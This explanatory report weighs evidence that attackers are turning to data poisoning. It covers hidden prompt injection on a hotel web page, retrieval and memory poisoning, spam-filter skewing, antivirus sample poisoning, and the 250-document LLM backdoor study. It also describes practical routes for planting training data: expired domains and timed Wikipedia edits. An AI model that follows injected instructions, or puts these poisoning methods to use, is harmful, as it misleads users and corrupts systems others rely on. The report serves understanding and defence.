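# Are attackers turning to data poisoning? Evidence and forecasts

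## What poisoning and data skewing are, and what would show a shift

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data that a machine-learning system learns from, so that the trained system behaves as the attacker wants. Data skewing is a related but looser term for flooding or biasing the data that a system learns from or looks up, which shifts its outputs in the attacker's favor. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for computer worms.

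Some security companies now describe such attacks as a present danger. Akamai, which sells defences, describes a "transition from theoretical research to active weaponization" in *Adversarial AI Attacks Explained*. A stronger claim is that attackers are giving up on breaking into computers and corrupting data instead. Either claim is hard to test without first deciding what counts as poisoning, how good the evidence for a given case is, and what numbers would show a shift.

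### How a model learns, and who can reach the data

A model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired answer, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this millions of times with further examples. A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail, and training it produces a boundary between those categories. The boundary is determined by the examples rather than by a rule someone wrote, so anyone who can supply examples can influence where it falls.

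In pre-training, a large language model, the kind behind chatbots, learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, most of it scraped from the web. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) for the most efficient training. Developers then fine-tune the model on much smaller datasets, such as sample answers that people have written and people's judgements about which of two answers is better.

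Outsiders can influence nearly all of this. Anyone can publish a web page. Some datasets are only lists of links, so a person who buys an expired domain on the list can change what later downloaders receive. Fine-tuning data often comes from many contributors. Systems that retrain on user reports learn from whoever files them, and *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers trying to exploit this at Gmail by reporting large amounts of spam as legitimate. Many developers also start from a model someone else trained, and researchers have shown that hidden behaviour in such a model can survive further fine-tuning.

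Attackers have two more routes after training. Many chatbots search the web or a document store for each question and add what they find to the text the model works from, which is called retrieval-augmented generation. Some assistants also keep notes from one conversation to the next. An attack through either route changes the model's answers without changing its parameters.

### One hotelier, many attacks

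A travel website, for example, might have an AI assistant that recommends hotels. Every month the site fine-tunes the assistant on past conversations and guest reviews. The assistant can search the web and stores notes about each customer. The site also uses a separate classifier to screen out fake reviews, and retrains it on users' reports. The owner of a bad hotel wants the assistant to recommend it.

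He could phish an employee's password, log in and move his hotel to the top of the list. That is conventional intrusion, meaning unauthorised access to computers or accounts. Nothing else he might try requires such access.

Suppose a hotel owner holds hundreds of conversations with a site's assistant, all written to end in praise of his hotel, and the site includes them in its next fine-tuning set. This is data poisoning in the strict sense. After the monthly training run, the preference is encoded in the model's parameters, and deleting the conversations does not remove it. A subtler version is the backdoor, a behaviour learned in training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. To create one, he plants the praise only in conversations that contain an odd phrase, then prints advertisements suggesting that customers ask the assistant about that phrase. The assistant works as before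 for anyone who doesn't use it. Vassilev and colleagues point out that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the later input.

Data skewing takes less skill. The hotelier pays for thousands of mildly favourable reviews, some perhaps true, and their number skews what the assistant learns about the town. When the target is a classifier, Bursztein calls this model skewing. The hotelier's helpers keep marking his fake reviews as genuine until the classifier's learned boundary shifts and the filter lets such reviews through. Bursztein, writing from experience with Google's defences, called model skewing the most common form of poisoning he and his colleagues observed. He also described the reverse, feedback weaponization, in which the helpers report a rival's honest reviews as fake so that the system penalises the rival.

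In evasion, the hotelier rewords one fake review until it gets past the filter, without changing the filter itself.

The remaining attacks work on what the assistant reads while in use:

- Prompt injection: he hides an instruction on his hotel's web page, in white letters on white, to recommend this hotel and omit its competitors. The assistant may follow it because, as Vassilev and colleagues explain, a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel.
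- Retrieval poisoning: he publishes a bogus ranking of the town's best hotels where the assistant's search will find it. The page contains no instruction, only false content that the assistant repeats.
- Memory poisoning: he gets a false note into the assistant's stored memory, to the effect that this customer always prefers his hotel, and the note colours every later conversation.

Some researchers call it "LLM grooming" when someone publishes material on hundreds of sites at once, hoping that language models will absorb it in training or cite it from a search.

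A practical way to tell these attacks apart is by what would undo them. The site has to retrain or replace a poisoned model. Blocking the bogus page undoes retrieval poisoning, and deleting the note undoes memory poisoning. An evasive review does no more harm once a moderator takes it down.

Writers define data poisoning differently, so any count of attacks depends on the definition used. Vassilev and colleagues limit the term to attacks on training data. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also counts tampering with pre-trained models and with "upstream knowledge repositories", which would include the hotelier's bogus ranking. The trade article *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, from ExecutiveGov, goes further, grouping hidden-instruction attacks on ChatGPT and Gemini with a training-data experiment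 and a propaganda network.

Even NIST's categories have changed between editions of its taxonomy. When NIST announced the previous edition in January 2024, it listed four main classes of attack: evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and "abuse" attacks, in which someone plants false information in a source that an AI system then absorbs. The index of the 2025 edition has no abuse class, and the edition treats poisoned knowledge bases as a technique of indirect prompt injection. Its glossary has no entry for data skewing or memory poisoning. Two firms with identical experiences could therefore honestly give different answers to a survey that asks whether they have suffered "data poisoning".

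### Grading the evidence

Public cases also differ a great deal in what they establish. Five grades are enough to sort them:

1. Laboratory demonstration. Researchers poison a model of their own and measure the result. A university team builds a copy of the travel assistant and corrupts it.
2. Researcher's demonstration on a live system. The team makes the real travel site's assistant recommend a hotel that does not exist, then tells the company.
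3. Attempt by a real actor. The hotelier himself, with money at stake, posts the fake conversations. Nobody knows whether they had any effect.
4. Attempt that changed a model's behaviour. Somebody compares the assistant before and after, and ties the difference to what the hotelier planted.
5. Documented harm. An identifiable guest books the hotel on the assistant's advice and loses by it.

Demonstrations by researchers show that an attack can work, but they are not direct evidence of what criminals and states are doing. Outside investigators have difficulty showing that an attempted attack changed a model, because they seldom have the earlier version for comparison and a chatbot may give a bad answer for many reasons unconnected with an attacker. MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI, has introduced a coarser classification, a filter that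 separates emerging techniques from mature ones.

Writers blur these grades often enough to matter. Hershkovitz devotes a chapter to four "prominent real-world" poisoning cases, but one is a 2018 research study in which small changes to medical data misdirected a model for dosing warfarin, a blood thinner. The study is a serious finding about how fragile such models are, but it belongs in the laboratory grade. Vassilev and colleagues are more careful with evasion. They list several successful attacks on commercial filters for malware and email, but add that these were researchers' demonstrations and led to no attacks in the wild.

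Evasion attacks have been documented in the wild, and these cases give some idea of what solid evidence looks like. ID.me, a face-recognition service that American states used to check benefit claims, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people in the second half of 2020. Federal prosecutors later said a New Jersey man had worn various wigs to get fake driving licences past the same service, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Another investigation examined 4,600 web-page images that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial ones. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred the images rather than use the elaborate optimisation methods in the research literature. Vassilev and colleagues report all three cases. In each, an operator looked for attacks and the result was either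 a count or an identified scheme.

### Three things "shift" could mean

People who say that attackers are shifting to poisoning may mean that there are more poisoning attacks than before, that poisoning makes up a larger share of all attacks, or that the same groups that used to break into computers now corrupt data instead (substitution). Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

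In an invented example, investigators record 10 poisoning cases and 1,000 intrusions in one year, then 40 poisoning cases and 5,000 intrusions some years later. The number of poisoning cases has quadrupled, but poisoning's share of the total has fallen from about 1.0% (10 of 1,010) to about 0.8% (40 of 5,040). Poisoning would have needed 50 cases in the later year to keep its share. On these numbers, attackers are doing more of both, but intrusion has grown faster.

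Substitution is even harder to show, because neither total records which groups carried out which attacks. Poisoning's share could rise while every ransomware gang carried on as before, if newcomers such as marketers, propagandists and aggrieved hotel owners took up data skewing. To show substitution, somebody would have to follow particular groups over time and find that their intrusions fell as their poisoning rose. Groups can also combine the two methods. A group that steals a password to alter a training set has committed both an intrusion and a poisoning attack, so it has not replaced one with the other.

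Whether attackers have much reason to switch depends partly on how hard poisoning is, and experts seem to contradict one another on this. Hershkovitz argues that the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, because attackers may only need to leave corrupted material where future systems will collect it. Alina Oprea, a co-author of NIST's taxonomy, called most of these attacks "fairly easy to mount" in the agency's 2024 announcement and said that a few dozen training samples could be enough. But the taxonomy's 2025 edition, which she also co-wrote, describes poisoning attacks as difficult to mount in the real world because they require control over the training process.

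Both are probably right, but about different parts of the job. Planting the material is cheap, but it is harder to get a particular model to learn from it and to find out whether it did. In the real cases that Vassilev and colleagues list, the targets were systems that kept updating on whatever the public sent them, so an attacker could see results quickly. Somebody who seeds the web for the next big language model has to wait for a training run that he can neither schedule nor observe, whereas he could use a stolen password the same day. This gives some reason to expect poisoning to grow alongside intrusion without replacing it, at least among criminals who need to be paid.

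### Why silence proves little

Intrusions leave traces such as logins from strange places, malicious software on a server, and sometimes a ransom note. The hotelier who posts reviews uses the site as its owners intended, so a security team has no break-in to find and the only traces are the reviews themselves.

How much the model itself reveals about poisoning depends on the attack. Vassilev and colleagues write that developers can usually detect an attack meant to wreck a model outright, because standard measures such as accuracy drop sharply. Attacks aimed at a few chosen inputs barely change those measures. Developers can try to clean the training data beforehand, but the cleaning methods work best when the poisoned fraction is large and do worse against the small, careful attacks that matter most. One group of researchers concluded that without some further assumption about the attack,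 nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. Another method trains a second model to recognise backdoored ones, but this requires training thousands of models for it to learn from. A further technique traces a poisoned output back to the training samples responsible, but it is useful only after somebody has noticed that something is wrong.

Poisoning is harder to find in large datasets. A joint study by Anthropic and two British institutes found that 250 tampered documents were enough to plant a backdoor, according to ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning*, and no one is going to read trillions of tokens to find them. Outsiders can't search most developers' data either, because few developers of large models publish the important details of their data sources.

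A company that does find something may not announce it either. Breach-notification laws mostly cover stolen or exposed personal information, and the hotelier took none. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts to manipulate their training data, as the Spanish newspaper Segre explains in *Envenenar la IA*, but that requirement doesn't oblige companies to disclose the attempts. Rules on reporting serious incidents may catch the worst cases, but a company can easily keep quiet about an attempt that caused no visible harm.

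The absence of publicly known poisoning attacks is weak evidence that none have happened. Suppose each attack independently has a 1% chance of becoming public. If there have been 100 attacks, the chance that the public has heard of none is 0.99^100, or about 37%. If there have been 1,000, it is less than 1 in 20,000. The 1% is made up, and the true figure surely differs between a crude flood of false reports and a backdoor that stays dormant. But on assumptions like these, an empty public record is compatible with scores of hidden attacks and hardly compatible with thousands.

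Better detection can also make the number of recorded attacks rise when the actual number hasn't. If 200 attacks take place every year and investigators catch 5% of them, they record 10. If their tools improve and they catch 20%, they record 40, the same quadrupling as before. A lack of recorded attacks also isn't evidence of a hidden wave, because the record would look much the same with or without one.

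## Spam filters, malware labels and Tay: early attacks on systems that learn from the public

Attackers were corrupting the data behind automated systems well before the recent warnings of a shift to data poisoning. Antivirus companies were receiving planted files by about 2009, Twitter users turned a Microsoft chatbot abusive in 2016, and spammers were reporting spam to Gmail as legitimate mail in 2017. None of these attackers had to break into anything, because the systems accepted and acted on what the public sent.

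### The SpamBayes experiment

By 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley had shown how this could work against a spam filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, they attacked SpamBayes, which had more than 700,000 downloads. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in good mail, then combines the scores of the words in a new message that most strongly indicate either one. The researchers assumed that an organisation retrains the filter about once a week on all its incoming mail. The attacker can email the organisation like anyone else, and the organisation correctly labels those emails as spam.

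Correctly labelled spam can still damage a spam filter if it is full of ordinary words. One version of the attack message contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. After training on a batch of these messages, the filter associates everyday words with spam and starts to treat legitimate email as suspicious.

The team trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the emails of the energy company Enron. A list of 90,000 words from Usenet discussion groups did more damage than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. When 101 messages containing the Usenet words were in the training set, about 1% of the total, the filter misclassified 36% of good mail. A user who has to search the spam folder for real mail may as well turn the filter off, which would help the spammer.

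As the researchers pointed out, the 1% figure is a little misleading because the attack messages were so long. The Usenet version with 204 messages held about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original training set. At 1%, or 101 messages, it would have held roughly three times as many, making up about three-quarters of the combined text.

They also tried a less noticeable attack, aimed at a single email. To keep a customer from seeing a competing bid, for example, a contractor could send the customer spam that mentions the competitor's name, products and staff. The team added 300 such messages to a training set of 5,000. Even when the attacker guessed only 30% of the words in the target email, the filter classified 60% of the targets differently, though the test included only 20 targets.

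One defence against the dictionary messages trained a small filter with and without each incoming message, and rejected the message if it made the filter noticeably worse. In a small trial it caught every dictionary message and rejected none of 120 ordinary spam messages. It failed against the attack on a single email, because that attack affects how the filter treats a message that hasn't arrived yet, and a test on old mail doesn't detect this.

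### False "not spam" reports at Gmail

The SpamBayes attack was a laboratory demonstration, but ten years later Bursztein described real spammers using the same kind of attack on Gmail by submitting false reports. He wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups did this regularly, with at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers were trying to get spam into the inbox, whereas the Berkeley experiment had kept good mail out of it.

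Bursztein's account is good evidence that the attempts took place, because he worked at Google, which received the reports. But he doesn't say whether any of the four attempts changed how the filter classified mail, or whether more spam reached users. He also doesn't name the groups or explain how Google told a coordinated campaign from many careless users. He gives no count for the winters before and after, so the four attempts can't show whether such attacks were becoming more common.

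These attackers were still spammers, and they skewed the filter to help them send spam. Conventional attacks on Google were thriving at the same time. Bursztein writes that when the price of bitcoin soared in late 2017, a surge of attackers tried to mine the currency on Google's cloud service, using stolen credit cards, compromised computers and accounts hijacked by phishing.

A much simplified filter shows what false reports can do. Suppose it has trained on 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 good ones, and the word "refinance" occurs in 900 of the spam messages and 10 of the good ones. If spam and good mail are equally common, the chance that a message containing the word is spam is the word's rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and good mail. This gives 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.01), or 98.9%. SpamBayes calculates its raw word scores the same way.

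Then spammers report 5,000 spam messages, all containing "refinance", as "not spam", and the filter adds them to its good mail.

| | Messages labelled good | Of these, with the word | Chance that a message with the word is spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 1,000 | 10 (1.0%) | 98.9% |
| All 5,000 false reports count | 6,000 | 5,010 (83.5%) | 51.9% |
| Only 50 false reports count | 1,050 | 60 (5.7%) | 94.0% |

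At 51.9% the word is useless as evidence. It can't count in a message's favour under this formula, because even if every good message contained "refinance", the score would only fall to 0.9 / 1.9, or 47%, and SpamBayes ignores words that score between 40% and 60%. Neutralising words still helps a spammer a lot, because each false report affects every word in the reported message. A filter that also used the reports to estimate how common spam is would do far worse. Only 900 of the 5,910 messages containing the word would carry the spam label, so the filter would put the chance of spam at 15%.

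Gmail's real filter was much harder to manipulate than this. It combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep-learning classifier and other techniques that Bursztein did not disclose, so a spammer who corrupted one word count would still have had to get past the other components.

Bursztein recommends three defences against skewing. The first is to limit how much of the training data any user, or small group of users or internet addresses, can supply. If the 5,000 reports come from 50 accounts and the filter counts one report from each, the result is the 94.0% in the table, and the word remains strong evidence of spam. But the limit does not stop 5,000 accounts that each report once, and Bursztein says rate limits across the industry have helped create a very active black market in accounts and addresses. The limit therefore makes the attack more expensive but does not prevent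 it.

The second defence is to compare the newly trained filter with the one it will replace, for instance by running both on the same traffic. In the simplified example, the old filter would give messages containing "refinance" a decisive score and the new one would give them a borderline score, no matter how many accounts the spammers had used. However, retraining on untampered data also changes verdicts, because spam changes, so somebody still has to work out why the two filters' verdicts differ. A patient attacker might also shift the boundary a little at each retraining, so that no single comparison looks alarming.

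The third defence, a fixed test set, helps against the patient attacker. Engineers collect known attacks and normal messages, and each new filter must classify them correctly before it goes into service. Because the test set stays the same while the filter drifts, a series of small shifts will eventually make the filter fail the test. The test does little against spam unlike anything the engineers have collected. The Berkeley defence had a similar problem with an email that hadn't arrived yet.

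With all this in place, the four attempts on Gmail may well have failed, but the spammers may also have kept trying because the attacks sometimes worked. Bursztein's account fits either possibility.

### Ratings as a weapon

Feedback weaponization needs less skill than skewing a spam filter. Bursztein's main example is from 2017, when a group of users of the message board 4chan tried to lower the ranking of CNN's app in the Google and Apple app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. He calls it one of the most egregious attempts he and his colleagues saw that year, but he doesn't report how far the ranking fell or whether CNN lost any users.

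This campaign would count as data poisoning if a store trained its ranking system on the ratings. If the stores only averaged them, a thousand false ratings would lower the average without corrupting a trained model. Bursztein classifies the campaign as poisoning.

Other attackers had commercial motives. Bursztein reproduces a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He advises never letting complaints trigger a penalty directly, and first checking whether they are authentic and what other evidence there is.

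He also warns about guessing who is responsible. Google had seen many cases in which attackers gave fake approval to legitimate content, either to cover their own tracks or to get Google to punish an innocent owner. The hotelier from the earlier example could buy thousands of obviously fake five-star reviews for his rival and wait for the travel site to penalise her. A moderator who assumed that whoever benefited from the reviews had bought them would wrongly blame the rival.

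### Tay

On 23 March 2016, Microsoft launched Tay, a Twitter chatbot meant to learn about language from its conversations. Within 24 hours, pranksters, many of them from 4chan and a similar board called 8chan, had drawn it into offensive exchanges, according to Fortune (2016). Tay began to post racist and sexist tweets of its own, and Microsoft shut it down.

Tay's output visibly changed, but it is less clear that the attackers changed the underlying model. In his apology, Microsoft's Peter Lee blamed a coordinated attack and admitted a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but did not explain the oversight. PCWorld reported, as many people believed at the time, that when users told Tay to "repeat after me", it both repeated the phrase and added it to its vocabulary.

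If Tay only repeated offensive words that users gave it, the problem was a badly chosen feature, and Microsoft could have fixed it by removing the command. If Tay later used the same language in conversations with other people, it had learned from what the pranksters fed it, which makes the incident a case of data poisoning.

The entry on Tay in ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue, takes the second view. It names the "repeat after me" function as the method and says that Tay went on to repeat the language unprompted to innocent users. The entry lists Microsoft as the reporter, but that doesn't necessarily mean the company confirmed the explanation. Its references are an IEEE article, entries in two incident databases and Lee's apology, which didn't describe the flaw, so the entry may only be repeating what outsiders had concluded.

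Poisoning is still the most likely explanation, because Microsoft built Tay to learn from its users. But the case is weak evidence that criminals are changing tactics. The attackers wanted to embarrass a large company and amuse themselves, and their success depended on Tay posting its mistakes publicly as it made them.

### Clean files made to look like malware

The early case with the clearest victims involved antivirus software. So much new malware appears that antivirus companies automate much of their work. Their software collects suspicious files, checks how other companies' products classify them, and generates signatures, which are patterns for recognising a file and others like it. Companies also exchange samples, often through VirusTotal, a Google service where people can upload a file to see how many antivirus products flag it. Sharing speeds up detection, but it also allows one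 company's mistake to spread to the others.

On 7 March 2013, Microsoft's automated antivirus system wrongly identified a Brother printer installer, an Epson service and a small file utility as malicious, according to *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013). The errors affected hundreds of thousands of Microsoft's customers and took up to eight hours to correct. Jia and Batchelder, who both worked at Microsoft, found that somebody had fed the system hundreds of clean files the day before, with fragments of antivirus detection patterns inserted in them. The system treated these files as malware and generated signatures that also matched the unaltered software.

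The attacks continued. *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, a conference presentation by Batchelder and Jia (2013), counted about 300 crafted clean files between early March and mid-April, and about 2,000 junk files from the end of April onwards. The second batch almost caused another false alarm. Other antivirus companies shared the files and wrote detections for them, and two of the files ended up in the set that the testing laboratory AV-Test used in August to rate antivirus products. Batchelder and Jia warned that "a new bad guy is weaponizing our antimalware products," so the term "weaponization", which Akamai now uses, is at least thirteen years old.

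Neither account describes Microsoft's system as a machine-learning model, so a strict count of poisoning attacks might leave this case out. That would be inconsistent, because the 2006 attack that NIST's taxonomy lists as the first poisoning was also aimed at a signature generator. Nelson and colleagues describe an academic attack of this type from the same year. The attacker first behaves suspiciously enough to trigger the signature generator, then sends traffic that resembles legitimate traffic, so the generator produces rules that block legitimate users. Somebody did much the same to Microsoft with files. The Microsoft case reaches the highest grade of evidence, documented harm.

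Microsoft responded much as Google later did with spam. It began screening for crafted clean files, tightened the matching rules for signatures, and monitored incoming data for anomalies. Batchelder and Jia also asked companies to vouch for the origin of the samples they shared. The pair searched three months of records for signs that someone had already used the weakness against a particular target. They found six suspicious events, none conclusive.

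### The allegation against Kaspersky

Nobody has publicly identified the attacker, partly because Microsoft chose not to look. Batchelder told his staff not to try, reasoning that the whole industry had a weakness and fixing it mattered more. That was a sensible use of engineers' time.

In August 2015 Reuters reported that two anonymous former employees had accused Kaspersky Lab, the Moscow antivirus company, of tricking rivals' products into flagging harmless files. The story ran in Australia as iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*. The former employees said the attacks continued off and on for more than ten years and peaked between 2009 and 2013. According to them, engineers would add malicious code to a common piece of software and submit the result anonymously to VirusTotal, hoping that rivals would then flag the genuine version as well. They said that Eugene Kaspersky, the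 company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks himself, partly to punish smaller firms that he thought were copying his products.

Kaspersky Lab (2015) called the accusations "meritless and simply false". It acknowledged one experiment, in 2010, in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal to show that other companies were copying verdicts without checking them. Kaspersky then published what it had done and gave the samples to the media. Reuters, which put the number of files at ten, reported that within a week and a half as many as 14 companies had declared all of them dangerous. Kaspersky also said it had been a victim in 2012, when an unknown source uploaded bad files and caused false detections in its products.

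Accounts from AVG and Avast confirm that somebody was doing this. AVG's former chief technology officer told Reuters that altered samples had arrived in waves, usually four times a year, for about four years until early 2013. Avast found many doctored network drivers in several language versions, and its chief operating officer suspected malware writers who "wanted to have some fun" at the industry's expense.

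The evidence against Kaspersky in particular is thin. The former employees claimed inside knowledge but declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters said it had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer incident at Microsoft. The peak the employees described fits the dates AVG gave, but this is weak support for their account. According to Kaspersky's statement, the leading antivirus companies met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to discuss the attacks, so by 2015 many people in the industry would have known roughly when they took place.

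Boris Sharov, the chief executive of Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main Russian competitor, was also sceptical. He told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) that Dr.Web had run a similar test, sending a testing laboratory slightly modified clean files and openly identifying them as such. Seven antivirus products flagged the files at once, and a week later half of the products did. Sharov said it wasn't clear to him that Kaspersky would have deliberately attacked another company, and he questioned the timing of the anonymous claims, which came as relations between Russia and the United States were worsening. KrebsOnSecurity also links to a later Reuters story whose headline describes an email containing a Kaspersky threat to "rub out" a rival. Such a threat would be evidence of hostility but wouldn't show who altered the files.

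Kaspersky had a motive, since it resented copycats and stood to gain if they embarrassed themselves. But as Bursztein warned about fake likes, the party that benefits from an attack didn't necessarily carry it out. There is good evidence that the attacks happened, though the attacker's identity is still unknown.

### The VirusTotal case of 2020

A later case in ATLAS, "VirusTotal Poisoning", does involve machine learning, at least according to MITRE. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Someone had submitted many samples of it to VirusTotal within a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74% and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that somebody had used metame, a tool that rewrites a program's code, to turn one real sample into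 many "mutant" variants. Several antivirus vendors classified the mutants as the ransomware family even though most wouldn't run.

MITRE's entry says that the mutants poisoned the dataset that machine-learning models use to recognise this ransomware, but it gives very little evidence. It doesn't name an affected model, compare any model before and after the incident, or report any customer who lost a file or missed an infection. It dates the incident only to 2020, lists the attacker as unknown and cites no references. An older copy on the *Case Studies Page* credits the report to Christiaan Beek of McAfee but also doesn't link to a published investigation.

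Even the uploader's purpose is unclear. Whoever flooded VirusTotal with broken copies of known ransomware may have been trying to corrupt what antivirus models learn. The uploader may instead have been a malware author checking which rewritten versions get past the scanners, to prepare for evasion, or a student trying out a free tool. The uploads and the vendors' labels are reasonably well established. MITRE classes the case as an incident, meaning an attack in the wild, but its entry doesn't contain enough evidence to show that anyone meant to poison a model or that any model changed.

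## Experiments on web-scale training data: what a few hundred documents can do

Researchers who train their own models can compare a poisoned copy with a clean one, which outsiders investigating the 2020 VirusTotal uploads could not do. Several teams have done this with language models, and articles and forecasts about data poisoning often cite one result, the 250-document finding.

These laboratory experiments all show what poisoned text does to a model that has trained on it. The evidence is more mixed on whether an outsider could get the text into the training data, and whether the effect would last until the model reached the public.

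### The 250-document study

In October 2025, a team from the UK government's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic published the largest poisoning experiment up to that time, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025). Earlier researchers had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. Because developers train larger models on more text, an attacker would then need more documents as models grow, and the attack would soon look impractical. The team tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough instead.

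The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio called Chinchilla-optimal after a study of how to get the best model from a fixed amount of computing. The team scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. To separate the effects of model size and amount of text, they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice the usual amount. This gave 24 configurations, and they trained each three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

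The backdoor was meant to make a model write normally until it encountered a trigger, the word SUDO in angle brackets, and then produce gibberish. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens of gibberish. Researchers call this a denial-of-service attack because it makes the model useless on any text that contains the trigger.

The team measured gibberish by perplexity, which is high when a text is hard to predict. Perplexity is exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability a model assigned to each token, so a text in which every token had a probability of 1 in 50 has a perplexity of 50. The researchers had each model continue 300 clean excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the two sets of continuations. They took a rise of more than 50 with the trigger as a clear sign that the backdoor worked.

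With 100 poisoned documents, the attack didn't work reliably in any model. With 250, it worked at every size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. With 500, the curves for the four sizes nearly overlapped throughout training, but they matched less closely with 250. Anthropic's published charts show that with 250 documents, the 600-million-parameter model reacted last and had the smallest final rise, about 240, while the two largest models reached 400 to 500, so the large models were, if anything, slightly easier to poison.

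The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The table compares this with the amount of training text for each model size and shows how many such documents an attacker would need to control 0.1% of that text.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,100 |
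| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.00105% | about 23,800 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,300 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 154,800 |

The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the extra text gave it no protection.

### Why more clean text doesn't dilute the poison

Souly and colleagues point out that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which would offset the dilution. The trigger probably matters too. Ordinary text hardly ever contains it, so training the model on another hundred billion tokens of ordinary text does almost nothing to contradict what it learned from the poisoned documents.

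The same pattern held for other behaviours. The team resumed the training of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share of the data from 0.1% to 5%, and success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. They needed roughly the same number of poisoned examples whether they used 1,000 clean examples or 100,000. They got a similar result with GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which they fine-tuned through the company's fine-tuning service.

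An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to plant more text as the training set grows, because the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. The near-constant number of documents applies to teaching a model a narrow habit attached to a trigger. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) trained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the text was corrupted, then compared their perplexity on clean text. They defined the damage as Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model ÷ perplexity of the clean one) − 1, and found that it roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. They prove that the exponent a would normally be 2 in a smooth, well-behaved model, so halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers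 and drifted with model size and training length, but the damage still depended on the poisoned share.

### What 250 documents have not been shown to do

Producing gibberish is one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues chose it partly because they could measure it before any fine-tuning. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that make a model write vulnerable code or ignore its safety training. It adds that nobody yet knew whether a near-constant number of poisoned documents would be enough to plant these backdoors.

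The models were also small by commercial standards, with at most 13 billion parameters. NIST's taxonomy gives a figure of 11 trillion training tokens for a 520-billion-parameter model, and 420,000 poisoned tokens would be about one in 26 million of those. The trend across the tested models gives some reason to think that a few hundred documents might still work at that size, but none of the tested models came close to it.

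The study also left out the two steps that an outsider can't control. The researchers added the documents to the training set themselves, and they didn't give the poisoned models the later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. They state that they did not demonstrate a successful end-to-end attack.

Anthropic argues that attackers' main obstacle has always been getting any particular document into a training set, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer. Anthropic used this argument to defend its decision to publish, so it had an interest in making the result sound less useful to attackers. The argument is still good, and other researchers have tested how hard it is to get documents included.

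### Getting documents into the data

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) describes two weak points in well-known datasets. One is expired domains, which affect datasets that are only lists of links, such as LAION-400M, with its roughly 400 million captioned images. For about $60, an attacker could have bought enough expired domains to control 0.01% of the dataset, or about 40,000 images. A dataset's publisher can prevent this by listing a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint, for each image. Downloaders can then reject any file that has changed, but they also lose images that a site has innocently resized.

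The second weak point is Wikipedia. Its volunteers usually remove vandalism quickly, but developers often train on periodic snapshots of the whole site. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in that copy even if a volunteer reverts it minutes later. Souly and colleagues cite Carlini's estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens this way, which they put at about 0.27% of Dolma, an open dataset for training language models.

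The share is much smaller in newer collections. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Altering 6.5% of those would affect about 0.004% of the collection. The two estimates aren't strictly comparable, since one is a share of tokens and the other a share of documents. Either share would be more than enough for an attacker who needs only a few hundred documents.

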